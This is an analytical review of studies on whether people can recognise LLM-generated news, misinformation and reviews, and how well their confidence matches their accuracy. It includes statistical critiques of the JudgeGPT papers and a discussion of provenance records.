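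A test by Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, fits this explanation. They had an LLM write 2,000 false claims about recent events, with varying amounts of guidance on persuasion, and had another model rate the claims while posing as American adults. Average believability on a seven-point scale rose from 2.68 without guidance to 2.94 with it. False claims that had circulated about the same events scored higher, at 3.13. No people rated these claims, so the test is only indirect evidence about human readers.

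When people and a model wrote up the same falsehood, readers believed the two versions about equally. In the European survey, the difference was a few hundredths of a point. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, Song, Suau and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 people in Spain and the United Kingdom items with a title and two paragraphs, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The items dealt with three false narratives, including the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type. Authorship had no significant effect on trust overall, though it did for some combinations of topic and stance. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because some items argued against the false narrative.

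| Study | Model | What the model received | Form | Belief in false items, AI-made v human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | A topic | Tweet | 11% v 8% |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | GPT-4 | The subject of COVID-19 | One-sentence statement | 36% v 50% |
| Song and colleagues | ChatGPT | A false narrative | Title and two paragraphs | No significant difference |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o | A false headline | Short item with picture | About 2.18 v 2.12 out of 4 |

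The studies also differ in topic, model and country, so we can't conclude from the table that the source of the claim explains the results. An experiment could test this by having one model both invent claims and retell existing ones. All four models are old by now, and a current one might invent more convincing falsehoods.

### How the survey compares with earlier research

For comparison, the meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 effect sizes covering 2,167 different news items. Overall, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news and leaned towards scepticism by 0.32 standard deviations. In the studies for which the researchers had individual answers, about 80% of participants rated true news above false news on average, and 59% leaned towards scepticism.

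In the European survey, the gap between ratings of real and false headlines was about 0.5 standard deviations, less than half the pooled figure from the meta-analysis. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because single ratings vary more than people's average ratings, which some of the pooled studies may have used. The choice of items probably matters too. Most of the false news in the meta-analysis came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and ordinary readers may find it harder to judge claims about a war in progress.

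The leaning towards scepticism is much closer to the pooled result. Pfänder and Altay measure it by comparing how far ratings of real and false items are from the ideal, which on this scale is 4 for real items and 1 for false ones. Real items were rated 1.40 points too low and false ones 1.15 points too high. The difference of 0.25 points is nearly 0.3 standard deviations, against a pooled 0.32. But studies that used a four-point scale, as this one did, averaged 0.51, so Europeans were less sceptical than participants in the most similar experiments.

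Pfänder and Altay excluded false news that researchers had made up, with a few exceptions, so their figures include almost no AI-made items. Guo and colleagues tested such items in an experiment with 749 American adults, mixing true claims with false ones written by GPT-4o. Without any training, people had a 76% chance of rating a true claim above a false one. The pooled gap of 1.12 corresponds to about 79%, and the European gap to roughly 65%, so AI-made falsehoods were not unusually hard to spot in this experiment.

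Guo and colleagues also tested a briefing on common persuasion tactics, with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false. The 76% rose to 80% (p = 0.047), but their main measure, the average gap between ratings of true and false claims, did not rise significantly (p = 0.39). Belief in true claims stayed the same. Ratings by degrees carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but researchers can score them in more than one way, and the choice of score can decide whether a result is significant.

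### Few items and stated sharing

The European survey's large sample makes its averages look more certain than they are. About 27,000 people gave eight ratings each, but those ratings covered only 24 items, with roughly 9,000 ratings per item. The statistical models account for differences between people and between countries, but not between items. If one or two of GPT-4o's stories happened to be unusually convincing, the small advantage for AI-made news could disappear with a different set of stories. The gap between real and false news also depends on which stories the researchers picked, all of which were about a single war.

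The survey also showed people only headlines with a little text. A full article gives readers more details to check against each other, but it gives a model more room to add plausible details, so the results may not hold for longer pieces.

Sharing is the weakest measurement, because people only said what they would do. They had also just rated how real the item seemed, which may have made them more careful than they are while scrolling. The gap of 8 percentage points between real and false items could be smaller on a real feed.

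*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines the actual sharing of 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections. According to the notes, 6,024 of the posts contained AI-generated material. An LLM rated 77% of these as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others. The AI-generated posts still received about 16% more reposts than the others after the researchers adjusted for topic, media, account size and other features.

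Less believable posts therefore spread further, a larger gap between belief and sharing than either survey found. But the LLM rated the posts with the information that all of them were misleading, and its ratings may not match those of readers scrolling past. Repost counts also depend on what X's algorithm shows people. And 87% of the AI-generated posts included an image, a video or an animation, so the comparison is weak evidence about written news.

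## The JudgeGPT study: separating "machine-written" from "false"

Stefkovics and Gere varied who wrote each news item but asked respondents only how real it seemed. Loth and colleagues ask about truth and authorship separately, on a website called JudgeGPT. A visitor reads a short piece of news and moves three sliders from 0 to 100. One rates its source, from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", another its authenticity, from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", and the third the visitor's familiarity with the topic. *Can Humans Tell?* analyses 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and concludes that "humans cannot reliably tell" whether a person or an LLM wrote a news article.

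Most of the texts came from six LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2, Google's Gemma, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. All are more than two years old, and the last three are small models that anyone can download. The researchers based the LLMs' texts on real news topics and checked them for factual consistency, so that readers would respond to style rather than to a model's mistakes. The human-written texts came from established news outlets and databases of known misinformation. Visitors saw texts in random order and didn't know how many came from machines.

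### What researchers can learn from two sliders

A reader who thinks a machine wrote an accurate weather report can't express that by choosing "real" or "fake". With separate sliders for authorship and truth, they can answer "machine" and "legitimate". Researchers can then see whether readers' doubts about authorship depend on their doubts about truth.

They seem to, according to Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, a companion paper from August with a slightly larger set of JudgeGPT data. It includes this breakdown of the machine-written texts:

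| | Readers called it machine-written | Readers called it fake |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written and true | 44.6% | 34.2% |
| AI-written and false | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Machines wrote all of these texts, so authorship can't explain the 14-point difference in the first column. Readers may have taken a doubtful story as a sign that a machine had written it, or the models may have written false stories in a more mechanical style.

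The second column shows a hit rate of about 75% and a false alarm rate of about 34%, which implies a d′ of about 1.1, compared with about 0.6 in the European survey. So these readers could tell true from false moderately well, and the negative result in *Can Humans Tell?* applies only to their ability to tell who had written the text.

This d′ is approximate because some of the August figures are inconsistent. The researchers report that readers detected 58.4% of AI-written texts. They also report source accuracy of 47.8% for the faster half of all judgements and 56.4% for the slower half, split at the median time of 34 seconds. Those average about 52%, which is too low to fit 58.4% when nearly all the texts were AI-written.

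Both columns may also be too high. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which has the earliest JudgeGPT data, reports that the site stores an untouched slider as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the August analysis, the researchers counted any score of 0.5 or more as "machine" or "fake", so a visitor who ignored the source slider got credit for spotting machine-written text.

### The five findings

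*Can Humans Tell?* has five findings:

| Finding | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Readers gave machine-written and human-written texts similar source ratings | t(2316) = 0.87, p = 0.38, d = 0.04 |
| This held for all six LLMs | Average source ratings of 0.44 to 0.55; F(5, 2349) = 1.92, p = 0.09 |
| People more familiar with fake news judged better; political orientation mattered little | r = 0.35 for source and 0.29 for authenticity, both p < 0.001; r = −0.10 for politics, p = 0.12 |
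| Readers fell into two groups, "Skeptics" and "Believers" | Two clusters, silhouette 0.41 |
| Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30 | Rolling averages, no test |

In the first row, d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The F in the second row comes from an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would produce. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

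### What 46 judgements of human-written text can show

About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human-written text. Loth and colleagues chose this mix because they mainly wanted to compare models with one another, and they acknowledge that a balanced design would have been stronger.

A p-value of 0.38 means that, if readers had no ability, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 38% of such experiments. It doesn't mean that readers have no ability, because with few enough human-written texts, almost any test would give a high p-value, however skilled the readers were.

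To show that readers can't tell human from machine writing, researchers need an equivalence test. In advance, they choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose they chose 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The reported d of 0.04 is well below that, but it assumes two groups of equal size. With 46 judgements in one group and 2,272 in the other, a t of 0.87 corresponds to a d of about 0.13. If readers rated the human texts as more human, the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.42. The data therefore can't rule out a difference of 0.4, twice the chosen limit.

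Ruling it out would have taken roughly 240 judgements of human-written text, about five times as many as they had. Even that many would be enough only if every judgement were independent, but many came from the same people.

Loth and colleagues also report that their result holds for the human-written texts alone. But individual ratings in the August data have a standard deviation of about 31 points on a 100-point scale, so an average of 46 such ratings is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Readers could therefore have leaned noticeably towards "human" on those texts without the researchers being able to confirm it.

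### Totals that do not match

Participants reportedly judged between 5 and 87 texts each, with a median of 12. For 1,054 people, that would require nearly 9,000 judgements, but the reported total averages 2.2 per person. The 1,054 may include people who registered and then judged few or no texts.

The ANOVA has a similar problem. Its second number, 2,349, should equal the number of ratings minus the number of models, which means 2,355 ratings of machine-written text, 37 more than all the judgements in the study. The August paper's table of six models also adds up to 2,355 ratings, but it includes Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and leaves out GPT-4. The ANOVA therefore probably used a different version of the data from the one the paper describes.

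The August table also casts doubt on the finding that all the models were equally hard to detect. Its source scores run from 0 for "human" to 1 for "machine". GPT-3.5's texts averaged 0.463 and Gemma's 0.545, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. An ANOVA calculated from the published averages and intervals gives an F of about 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.004, not the reported 1.92 and 0.09. The true p-value would be somewhat higher because some people rated several texts. Still, the two models' averages differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so readers may have noticed something in the writing of Gemma, the smaller model.

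In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth and colleagues reported an average of 0.20 for GPT-4, much closer to "human" than the next lowest model average, 0.44. In *Can Humans Tell?*, all six averages lie between 0.44 and 0.55, and the researchers don't explain why GPT-4 no longer stands out.

### Familiarity with fake news

The evidence that familiarity improves judgement is much weaker in the August paper than in the two earlier ones:

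| Paper | People | Judgements | Correlation between familiarity and source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eroding the Truth-Default* (data to December 2025) | 154 | 918 | 0.35 |
| *Can Humans Tell?* | 1,054 | 2,318 | 0.35 |
| *Interrupting the Chain* (August 2026) | 504 | 2,438 | Between −0.12 and 0.12 |

The first two papers have the same correlations for source (0.35), authenticity (0.29) and political orientation (−0.10), although the second has two and a half times as many judgements. An exact match is unlikely with so much new data, so the researchers may have carried the figures over from the first paper. The p-value of 0.12 for political orientation also fits a sample of about 240 people. With 1,054 people, a correlation of −0.10 would have a p-value of about 0.001, making it statistically significant, though still weak.

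In August, Loth and colleagues reported that people more familiar with fake news were more suspicious (r = 0.20) but hardly more accurate. They repeat this conclusion in *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an overview of their research. Neither paper explains why the earlier correlation was so much higher.

The mix of texts probably explains the correlation. When machines write 98% of the texts, a visitor who always suspects a machine is nearly always right, so a measure of suspicion can easily be mistaken for a measure of accuracy. The captions to the earlier papers' graphs of these correlations do refer to "judgment scores", meaning the slider positions, not accuracy. The 0.35 correlation is therefore poor evidence that knowing about fake news makes people better at recognising machine-written text. People also rated their own "familiarity" in a single question, though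 *Can Humans Tell?* calls it "domain expertise".

The same caution applies to the Skeptics, who gave low ratings to everything, and the Believers, who gave high ones. The two groups differ in response bias, but not necessarily in skill. The grouping method returns however many groups researchers ask for. The researchers chose two partly because of the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, but their earliest paper described three. A score of 0.41 suggests moderate separation, and many readers probably fall between the two groups.

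### Whether readers get tired

In the August paper, readers' accuracy at judging whether news was fake fell from 71.2% on their first ten texts to 60.9% on texts 21 to 30. Their accuracy at judging whether a person or a machine had written the text stayed at about 56%. Loth and colleagues call this "asymmetric cognitive fatigue" and suggest that a propagandist could wear readers out by flooding them with stories.

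The 504 participants averaged fewer than five judgements each, so most never reached text 21, and a smaller group judged the later texts. If the people who stayed longest were worse judges from the start, accuracy would fall even without fatigue. Loth and colleagues call the trend exploratory and say a proper test must account for dropout and differences between people.

The timing also differs between the papers. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy was still rising at 15 to 20 texts and fell only after about 30, as readers increasingly answered "fake". Readers who answer "fake" more often catch more of the fakes, so any drop in overall accuracy would have to come from wrongly doubting real news. The researchers don't report how missed fakes and wrongly doubted real news changed over time, so growing suspicion of real news could look like exhaustion. To separate suspicion from exhaustion, they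 would need to follow the same readers through a fixed number of texts and calculate d′ and response bias at each stage.

### Comparing two texts at once

A November 2026 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) gives a more precise answer about whether people can identify a text's source. Its authors include Tiago Ventura, Lisa Singh and Sejin Paik of Georgetown University, according to a university release carried by Targeted News Service. They asked 1,122 people to tell real social media posts about the 2024 American presidential debate from AI-generated ones. Participants identified the AI-generated posts in 58.6% of comparisons, according to *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) from SMC España, a Spanish organisation that collects scientists' reactions to new research. SMC España describes this as barely above chance.

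The effect is small but well above what guessing would produce. Even if each person had made only one comparison, a group of guessers would rarely have got more than 53% right. Participants did better with posts from TikTok than with posts from X. They tended to take a negative tone as a sign of a human author and a positive tone as a sign of AI.

Loth and colleagues happen to report the same figure, 58.6%, but theirs is a hit rate, the share of false AI-written texts that readers called machine-written. Interpreting it requires knowing how often readers also called human-written text machine-written, and even the August data contain at most 83 judgements of human-written text.

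In a paired comparison, a reader sees one human-written text and one machine-written text and picks the one a machine wrote. This has two advantages over rating texts one at a time.

The larger advantage of comparing two texts is that the reader doesn't need a cut-off. A reader judging a single text must decide how mechanical it has to sound before it counts as machine-written, and people set that point differently. One person's 40 on the slider may mean the same as another's 70. When researchers pool ratings from many people, these varying cut-offs add noise that can hide a small real difference. In a pair, the same reader judges both texts, so the variation cancels out. JudgeGPT visitors could rarely make such a comparison because people wrote only 2% of the texts. Someone who judged 12 would have had about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one human-written text.

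A pair also gives the reader more information than a single post. Suppose, as in signal detection theory, that readers' impressions of human and machine texts follow two overlapping bell curves whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart. A reader then gets Φ(d′/√2) of pairs right, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve's area below x. A score of 58.6% implies a d′ of about 0.31. The same reader, judging posts one at a time with no bias towards either answer, would score Φ(d′/2), or about 56%.

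An ability of 0.31 standard deviations falls within the interval estimated from the JudgeGPT data, if readers in that study rated human text as more human. With only 46 human-written texts, a test like the one in *Can Humans Tell?* would miss an ability of that size nearly half the time, and more often if people used the slider differently. The two studies are therefore compatible, although one used news and the other short political posts, which may be easier or harder to judge.

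Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that the PNAS researchers wrongly assume people wrote all the posts collected from social media. Some may have come from automated accounts or from people who used AI. The researchers relied on a program called Botometer to identify automated accounts, and Gayo Avello cites several studies that cast doubt on its reliability.

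If this is right, the 58.6% understates how well readers can tell the difference. If AI had written a fifth of the supposedly human posts, readers could only guess in those comparisons, so they would have to be right about 61% of the time in the rest to reach 58.6% overall.

Other researchers had found similarly low scores. In 2024, Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies of how well people detect AI-made media and found 52% accuracy for text. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), a survey of more than 3,000 people, most participants were guessing. But participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) picked out the genuine Reddit conversation 61% of the time when the other came from an LLM. They found Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, significantly harder to spot than GPT-4o. Conversation length made no significant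 difference.

These results suggest that ordinary readers have a slight ability to recognise machine-written text, though some expert readers do far better. An average of 52% could also hide large differences between models, kinds of text and readers.

### Records of where a text came from

In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth and colleagues call reliance on "user vigilance" a "failed policy" and argue for mandatory provenance records, which document where a piece of content came from. They favour C2PA, a standard that attaches a cryptographically signed history to a file when someone creates it. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

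The case for such records holds even if readers have some ability, because someone who is right in 59% of comparisons still makes far too many mistakes to rely on their own judgement. In a related point about automatic filters, Gayo Avello says that people can recognise spam but use spam filters because it is annoying.

But a provenance record helps only with the question on the source slider. It establishes who signed something, not whether it is true. Loth and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, which calls this the "validity gap." A newspaper could sign an accurate weather report that an LLM drafted, and a propagandist could sign a false story written by hand.

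Readers may also treat the answer to one question as the answer to the other. Loth and colleagues describe a study by Nakano and colleagues in which disclosing AI authorship generally made readers trust a text less, though readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. An AI label on the weather report could therefore make people doubt accurate information.

Text is also harder to track than photographs. The December 2025 version of C2PA added support for plain text, but Loth and colleagues note that people can remove the provenance records. They also warn that embedded details about an author could endanger whistleblowers and activists. Some developers add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which may remain after the record is removed. If most human-written articles carry no record either, readers can infer very little from a missing one.

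## How far readers' confidence matches their accuracy

A reader who is right in only 59% of comparisons could still avoid many mistakes by knowing which answers were guesses and looking those stories up. To find out whether readers can tell when they are guessing, researchers have to ask them how sure they are of each answer.

### Two readers with six right answers

Suppose Readers C and D each judge ten articles as real or fake, and each gets six right. After each answer, they say how likely it is to be correct, with 50% meaning a pure guess. C says 80% every time. D says 90% for five articles and gets all five right, then says 50% for the other five and gets one right.

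Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. C and D are both 60% accurate. C's mean confidence is 80%, so C is overconfident by 20 percentage points. D's mean confidence is 70%, so D is overconfident by 10 points.

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier devised a score for weather forecasts that works equally well for readers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a reader's stated confidence, written as a proportion, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. C gets 0.04 for each of the six right answers and 0.64 for each of the four wrong ones, an average of 0.28. D gets 0.01 for each of the five sure answers and 0.25 for each of the others, an average of 0.13. C would have had a better score, 0.25, by saying 50%, the confidence of a guess, every time.

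The score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating calibration error and resolution starts with grouping a reader's answers by stated confidence. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right, averaged over all the answers. Resolution is the squared gap between that share and the reader's overall accuracy, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is overall accuracy multiplied by one minus overall accuracy, which is 0.24 for both readers.

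| | Reader C | Reader D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 10 points |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.13 |

D's calibration error is slightly larger than C's, because D got only one of the five "50%" answers right when two or three would be expected. D's entire advantage comes from resolution, because D's confidence separates a group of answers with no mistakes from a group that contains all four, while C's confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong.

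### Confidence in judging product reviews

One of the clearest recent experiments on confidence used product reviews rather than news. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were genuine Amazon reviews, and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, wrote the other half. The researchers had told the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

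Participants imagined that they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department. They marked each review "Real" if they thought a person had written it or "Fake" if they thought an AI had, then rated their confidence. They got no feedback. Because they were judging who wrote very short, informal texts, the results are only indirect evidence of how people judge news.

Participants' accuracy was 50.8%. They called 36% of the AI-written reviews fake, but also 34% of the genuine ones, so they could barely tell them apart and leaned towards "real". Their mean confidence was 67.0. If that figure is a percentage chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 16 points, but the paper doesn't define the ends of the confidence scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

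Meng and colleagues found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy, but they appear to have compared people's averages, which is a weak test here. The standard deviation of scores was 8 points, and it would have been about 7 if everyone had guessed on all 50 reviews. Most of the variation between participants was therefore luck, which confidence could not have predicted. To measure resolution, researchers would need to check whether each person was more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

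Confidence fell steadily during the task, with a correlation of −0.64 between a review's position and its average confidence rating, but only by 0.065 points per review, or about 3 points over the session. Accuracy rose slowly and levelled off at about 51.5% after the 35th review. Meng and colleagues suggest that participants worked out some rough rules but became less certain that the rules worked. By the end, participants still rated their confidence at about 65, though their accuracy was little better than chance.

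### When the surest answers are the wrong ones

In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) suspect that a better writing model might both mislead readers and make them more confident. Their online survey in Japan used public comments, the texts citizens send to government agencies about proposed policies. Each of 403 participants read eight texts, one by a person and seven by different LLMs. They rated how human or AI-like each text seemed, with a middle option for "neither", then rated their confidence from 1 ("not confident at all") to 6 ("extremely confident").

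Participants judged the machine-written comments to be AI-written 44% of the time, and the human-written one 48% of the time. The comment by OpenAI's o1 fooled the most people. About 59% thought a person had written it, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4o's comment. People were also somewhat more confident in their judgement of o1's comment than of GPT-4o's. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.4 times as high (95% interval about 1.03 to 1.95).

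Zaitsu and colleagues conclude that more advanced models may make people more confident in wrong answers. Their survey only partly supports this. Participants read a single comment from each model, so the difference in confidence could come from the subject or wording of those two comments. The researchers also compared average confidence between texts, not between right and wrong answers to the same text, so the people fooled by o1 may have been no more confident than those who weren't.

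Stronger evidence comes from the Czech Republic. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words each. One passage in each pair came from a collection of human writing in many genres, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. For each of 17 pairs, participants picked the passage they thought was human and said how confident they were. To test learning, the researchers told one group whether they were right after every pair and the other group only at the end.

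People who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. This is worse than C's flat 80%, because a reader who relied on their confidence would have trusted the wrong answers. Feedback improved both accuracy and calibration, and largely removed the problem.

Readers are probably confident in wrong answers because they start with mistaken ideas about how machines write. For example, participants initially expected AI text to be stylistically rigid. When a passage closely fits a mistaken idea, readers answer confidently but wrongly. Ordinary readers rarely find out who wrote an article, so they have little chance to correct these ideas.

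An earlier study by Köbis and Mossink, cited by Zaitsu and colleagues, was more encouraging. People struggled to recognise poems by GPT-2, a much weaker model, but accuracy and confidence rose together.

### Confidence in general and confidence in one headline

Researchers studying news have mostly asked people how good they are at spotting fakes in general. Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, surveyed 8,285 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. Respondents rated the accuracy of 12 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, eight from mainstream outlets and four that fact-checkers had found false. They then estimated what percentage of Americans were worse than them at recognising made-up news.

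About 90% of respondents rated themselves above average. Three in four overestimated their rank, and the average respondent put themselves 22 percentiles too high. Self-ratings barely correlated with skill (0.08 and 0.10 in the two surveys). The lowest-scoring quarter of respondents ranked themselves around the 63rd percentile, and the highest-scoring quarter around the 74th.

The researchers interpret this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people are the least aware of their lack of skill. But the pattern would also appear if self-ratings were mostly unrelated to skill. If everybody guessed "about the 69th percentile", the worst judges would be the most overconfident and the best would underestimate themselves.

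Lyons and colleagues also found that overconfident people were more willing to like or share false stories and, in one of the two surveys, more likely to visit websites that publish them. They measured overconfidence as self-rated rank minus actual rank, so a poor judge of news who rates themselves average counts as overconfident. When they entered the two ranks separately, only actual rank significantly predicted visits to these websites. They acknowledge that the survey can't show that overconfidence causes any of these behaviors.

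People can overestimate their own ability and still know when they can't tell whether a particular headline is true. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, measured both kinds of confidence in the same people. Participants first guessed what six very blurry images showed and estimated how many they had got right. The task was so hard that these estimates were unrelated to their actual scores, so the estimates measured general self-confidence. Participants then judged whether each of 20 headlines was true (half were false) and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

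In the first experiment, with 503 people, judgements made with more confidence were more accurate. The gap between how often people believed true and false headlines was about 10 percentage points wider for each standard deviation of extra confidence in a judgement, but about 7 points narrower for each standard deviation of extra general confidence. In a repeat with 498 people from another panel, the gap was about 13 points wider for each standard deviation of extra confidence in a judgement, but general confidence made no significant difference (p = 0.31).

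Readers are somewhat more accurate about ordinary headlines when they are more confident, but this seems to hold mainly for true headlines. In the first experiment, extra confidence raised belief in true headlines by 9 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 10-point widening in the gap between belief in true and false headlines. Confident judgements of false headlines were hardly more accurate than hesitant ones, and Banerjee and colleagues say the results for false headlines varied between samples.

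When news is hard enough to judge, readers can also be as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024), in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, gave each of 258 French students 48 short statements from the press about ecology, democracy and social justice. They chose statements that test readers had found hard to judge, such as a claim that greenhouse gas emissions in France fell by 4% in 2018 for the first time. Accuracy was 51.6%, and about the same whether students felt sure or unsure. Confidence explained 0.12% of the variation in whether answers were right.

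The two studies' results probably differ because one task was harder than the other. When readers are right close to 50% of the time overall, their sure answers can be better than chance only if their unsure answers are worse than chance, which happens only when some items mislead them. This may also be why Meng and colleagues found no link between confidence and accuracy for product reviews.

### Confidence before and after a test

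Spitale and colleagues measured confidence more simply. Before and after judging the human and GPT-3 tweets, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could recognise disinformation and, separately, AI-written text. They gave the later ratings before seeing their scores.

| Task | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true tweets from false ones | About 84% | 3.05 | 3.49 |
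| Telling human tweets from AI-written ones | About 50% | 2.69 | 1.70 |

Participants' confidence rose on the task they were good at and fell sharply on the one where they were guessing. The researchers attribute the rise to the inoculating effect of reading disinformation critically. They explain the fall with what they call "resignation theory", the idea that people may give up trying when they face a lot of text that is hard to assess.

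A simpler explanation for both changes is that people noticed while answering that one task was fairly easy and the other wasn't, and adjusted their confidence accordingly. The small decline in confidence among the product-review participants fits this too. But a single rating at the end can't show whether readers knew which tweets they had misjudged, and a rating of 3.49 on a five-point scale can't be subtracted from an accuracy of 84% to find the gap between confidence and accuracy.

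No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected a separate confidence rating for each item of LLM-written news. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 2,340 British participants labelled texts, including the openings of news articles, as written by a person or an AI. They labelled 62% of the texts by Meta's Llama 3 as human, but that percentage doesn't separate confident answers from guesses. The JudgeGPT sliders that Loth and colleagues used have "certainly" at both ends, but they record the answer and its strength in a single number.

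### What a confidence rating measures

People vary in how they use confidence scales, as they do with JudgeGPT's sliders, so a mean confidence of 67 could partly reflect how readers use the scale. This affects estimates of overconfidence most, because they depend on the absolute level of the ratings. Estimates of resolution are less affected if researchers compare each rating with the same reader's other ratings, as Banerjee and colleagues did when they plotted each rating relative to that reader's average.

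Confidence may also reflect knowledge of a topic. Someone who follows health policy closely will probably be surer and more accurate about a headline on vaccines than about one on a foreign election. Their confidence would then track their accuracy even if they had no special insight into their own judgement. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know which stories to look up, but a psychologist testing whether people can detect their own mistakes would have to hold knowledge constant. Guigon and colleagues used students' familiarity and agreement with organisations active on each topic as a rough proxy for knowledge, and found no significant effect on confidence.

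The hardest objection to answer is that a slider position isn't a probability. Guigon and colleagues tried to get real probabilities by paying students in a way that rewarded honest answers. Students stated the chances out of 100 that their judgement was right, and the computer then drew a "robot" whose accuracy was a random number from 1 to 100. If the student's stated confidence was at least as high as the robot's accuracy, the student won money if their judgement was right. Otherwise the robot answered instead, and the student won with a probability equal to its accuracy. Students who overstated their confidence risked keeping their own judgement when the robot was more accurate, and those who understated it risked handing the decision to a less accurate robot.

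Students often reported confidence below 50. With only two possible answers, someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of being right should give the other answer and claim 80%. These students were probably using the low end of the slider to express a weak feeling. Any group whose accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of confidence would look underconfident below 50 and overconfident above it, which is how Guigon and colleagues describe these students.

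Asking readers to rate their confidence may also change their answers. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Litwin, Paulewicz and Siedlecka in which reporting confidence made people less accurate on a perceptual task. Nobody seems to have tested this with news, though a simple test would be to ask only half of the participants how sure they are.

### Which stories readers stop to check

Resolution matters most when a reader has time to look up only some of the articles. Suppose C and D look up every article they are less than 75% sure about, and looking it up always settles whether it is real. C looks up nothing and keeps all four mistakes. D looks up five articles and corrects all four. If C looked up five articles at random, C would catch two mistakes on average.

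Readers seem to use their confidence in this way. After each judgement, the French students could choose to receive a fact-checking article about the statement, and could bid some of their payment to make sure they got their choice. They asked for an article 42% of the time, and more often when they were unsure. The odds of asking were 6.4 times as high at the lowest confidence as at the highest for statements they judged false, and 2.6 times as high for statements they judged true.

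The students' confidence did not indicate whether they were right, so they might as well have chosen at random which statements to read articles about. A student who got about 23 of the 48 statements wrong and asked for articles on 42% of all the statements would have covered roughly ten of the mistakes and missed the other 13. The students were also especially unlikely to ask about statements they had confidently dismissed as false, so readers who behave the same way would seldom discover that they had wrongly rejected a true report.

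This is a pessimistic case, because Guigon and colleagues picked statements that most readers would get wrong, and the people who made them hadn't meant to deceive anyone. With the ordinary headlines in the 2026 experiments, checking the ones readers are unsure about should work better than checking at random. It would still miss many fakes if readers believe false headlines about as often when they are sure as when they are unsure, as they did in the first of those experiments.

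Banerjee and colleagues warn that campaigns to make people less confident could backfire by lowering confidence in individual judgements along with general self-confidence. Readers who became equally doubtful about every story would lose a useful guide to what needs checking. The researchers suggest encouraging people to rely on how sure they are of each judgement instead of on their general self-confidence, but they haven't tested whether this advice helps.

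The advice to check what one doubts would suit truth judgements better than source judgements. The Czech participants who received no feedback would have done worse by following it, because they would have checked the pairs they doubted and left alone the ones they most often got wrong.

Asking a chatbot would not have helped the people who judged product reviews. Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven LLMs from early 2025 or before, including ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes. The models scored between 36% and 50%, with a mean confidence of about 86, so they were more confident than the human participants but no more accurate. Newer models may do better, but a reader who consults one still needs to know how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

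## The Virginia Tech study: six questions instead of one

Most researchers who show readers LLM-written news record only whether those readers judge it real or fake. In *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024), most of them at Virginia Tech, criticized earlier work for looking only at accuracy and neglecting people who "lacked confidence in their responses". They wanted to know what leads someone to a verdict, so they had people score each article on six measures.

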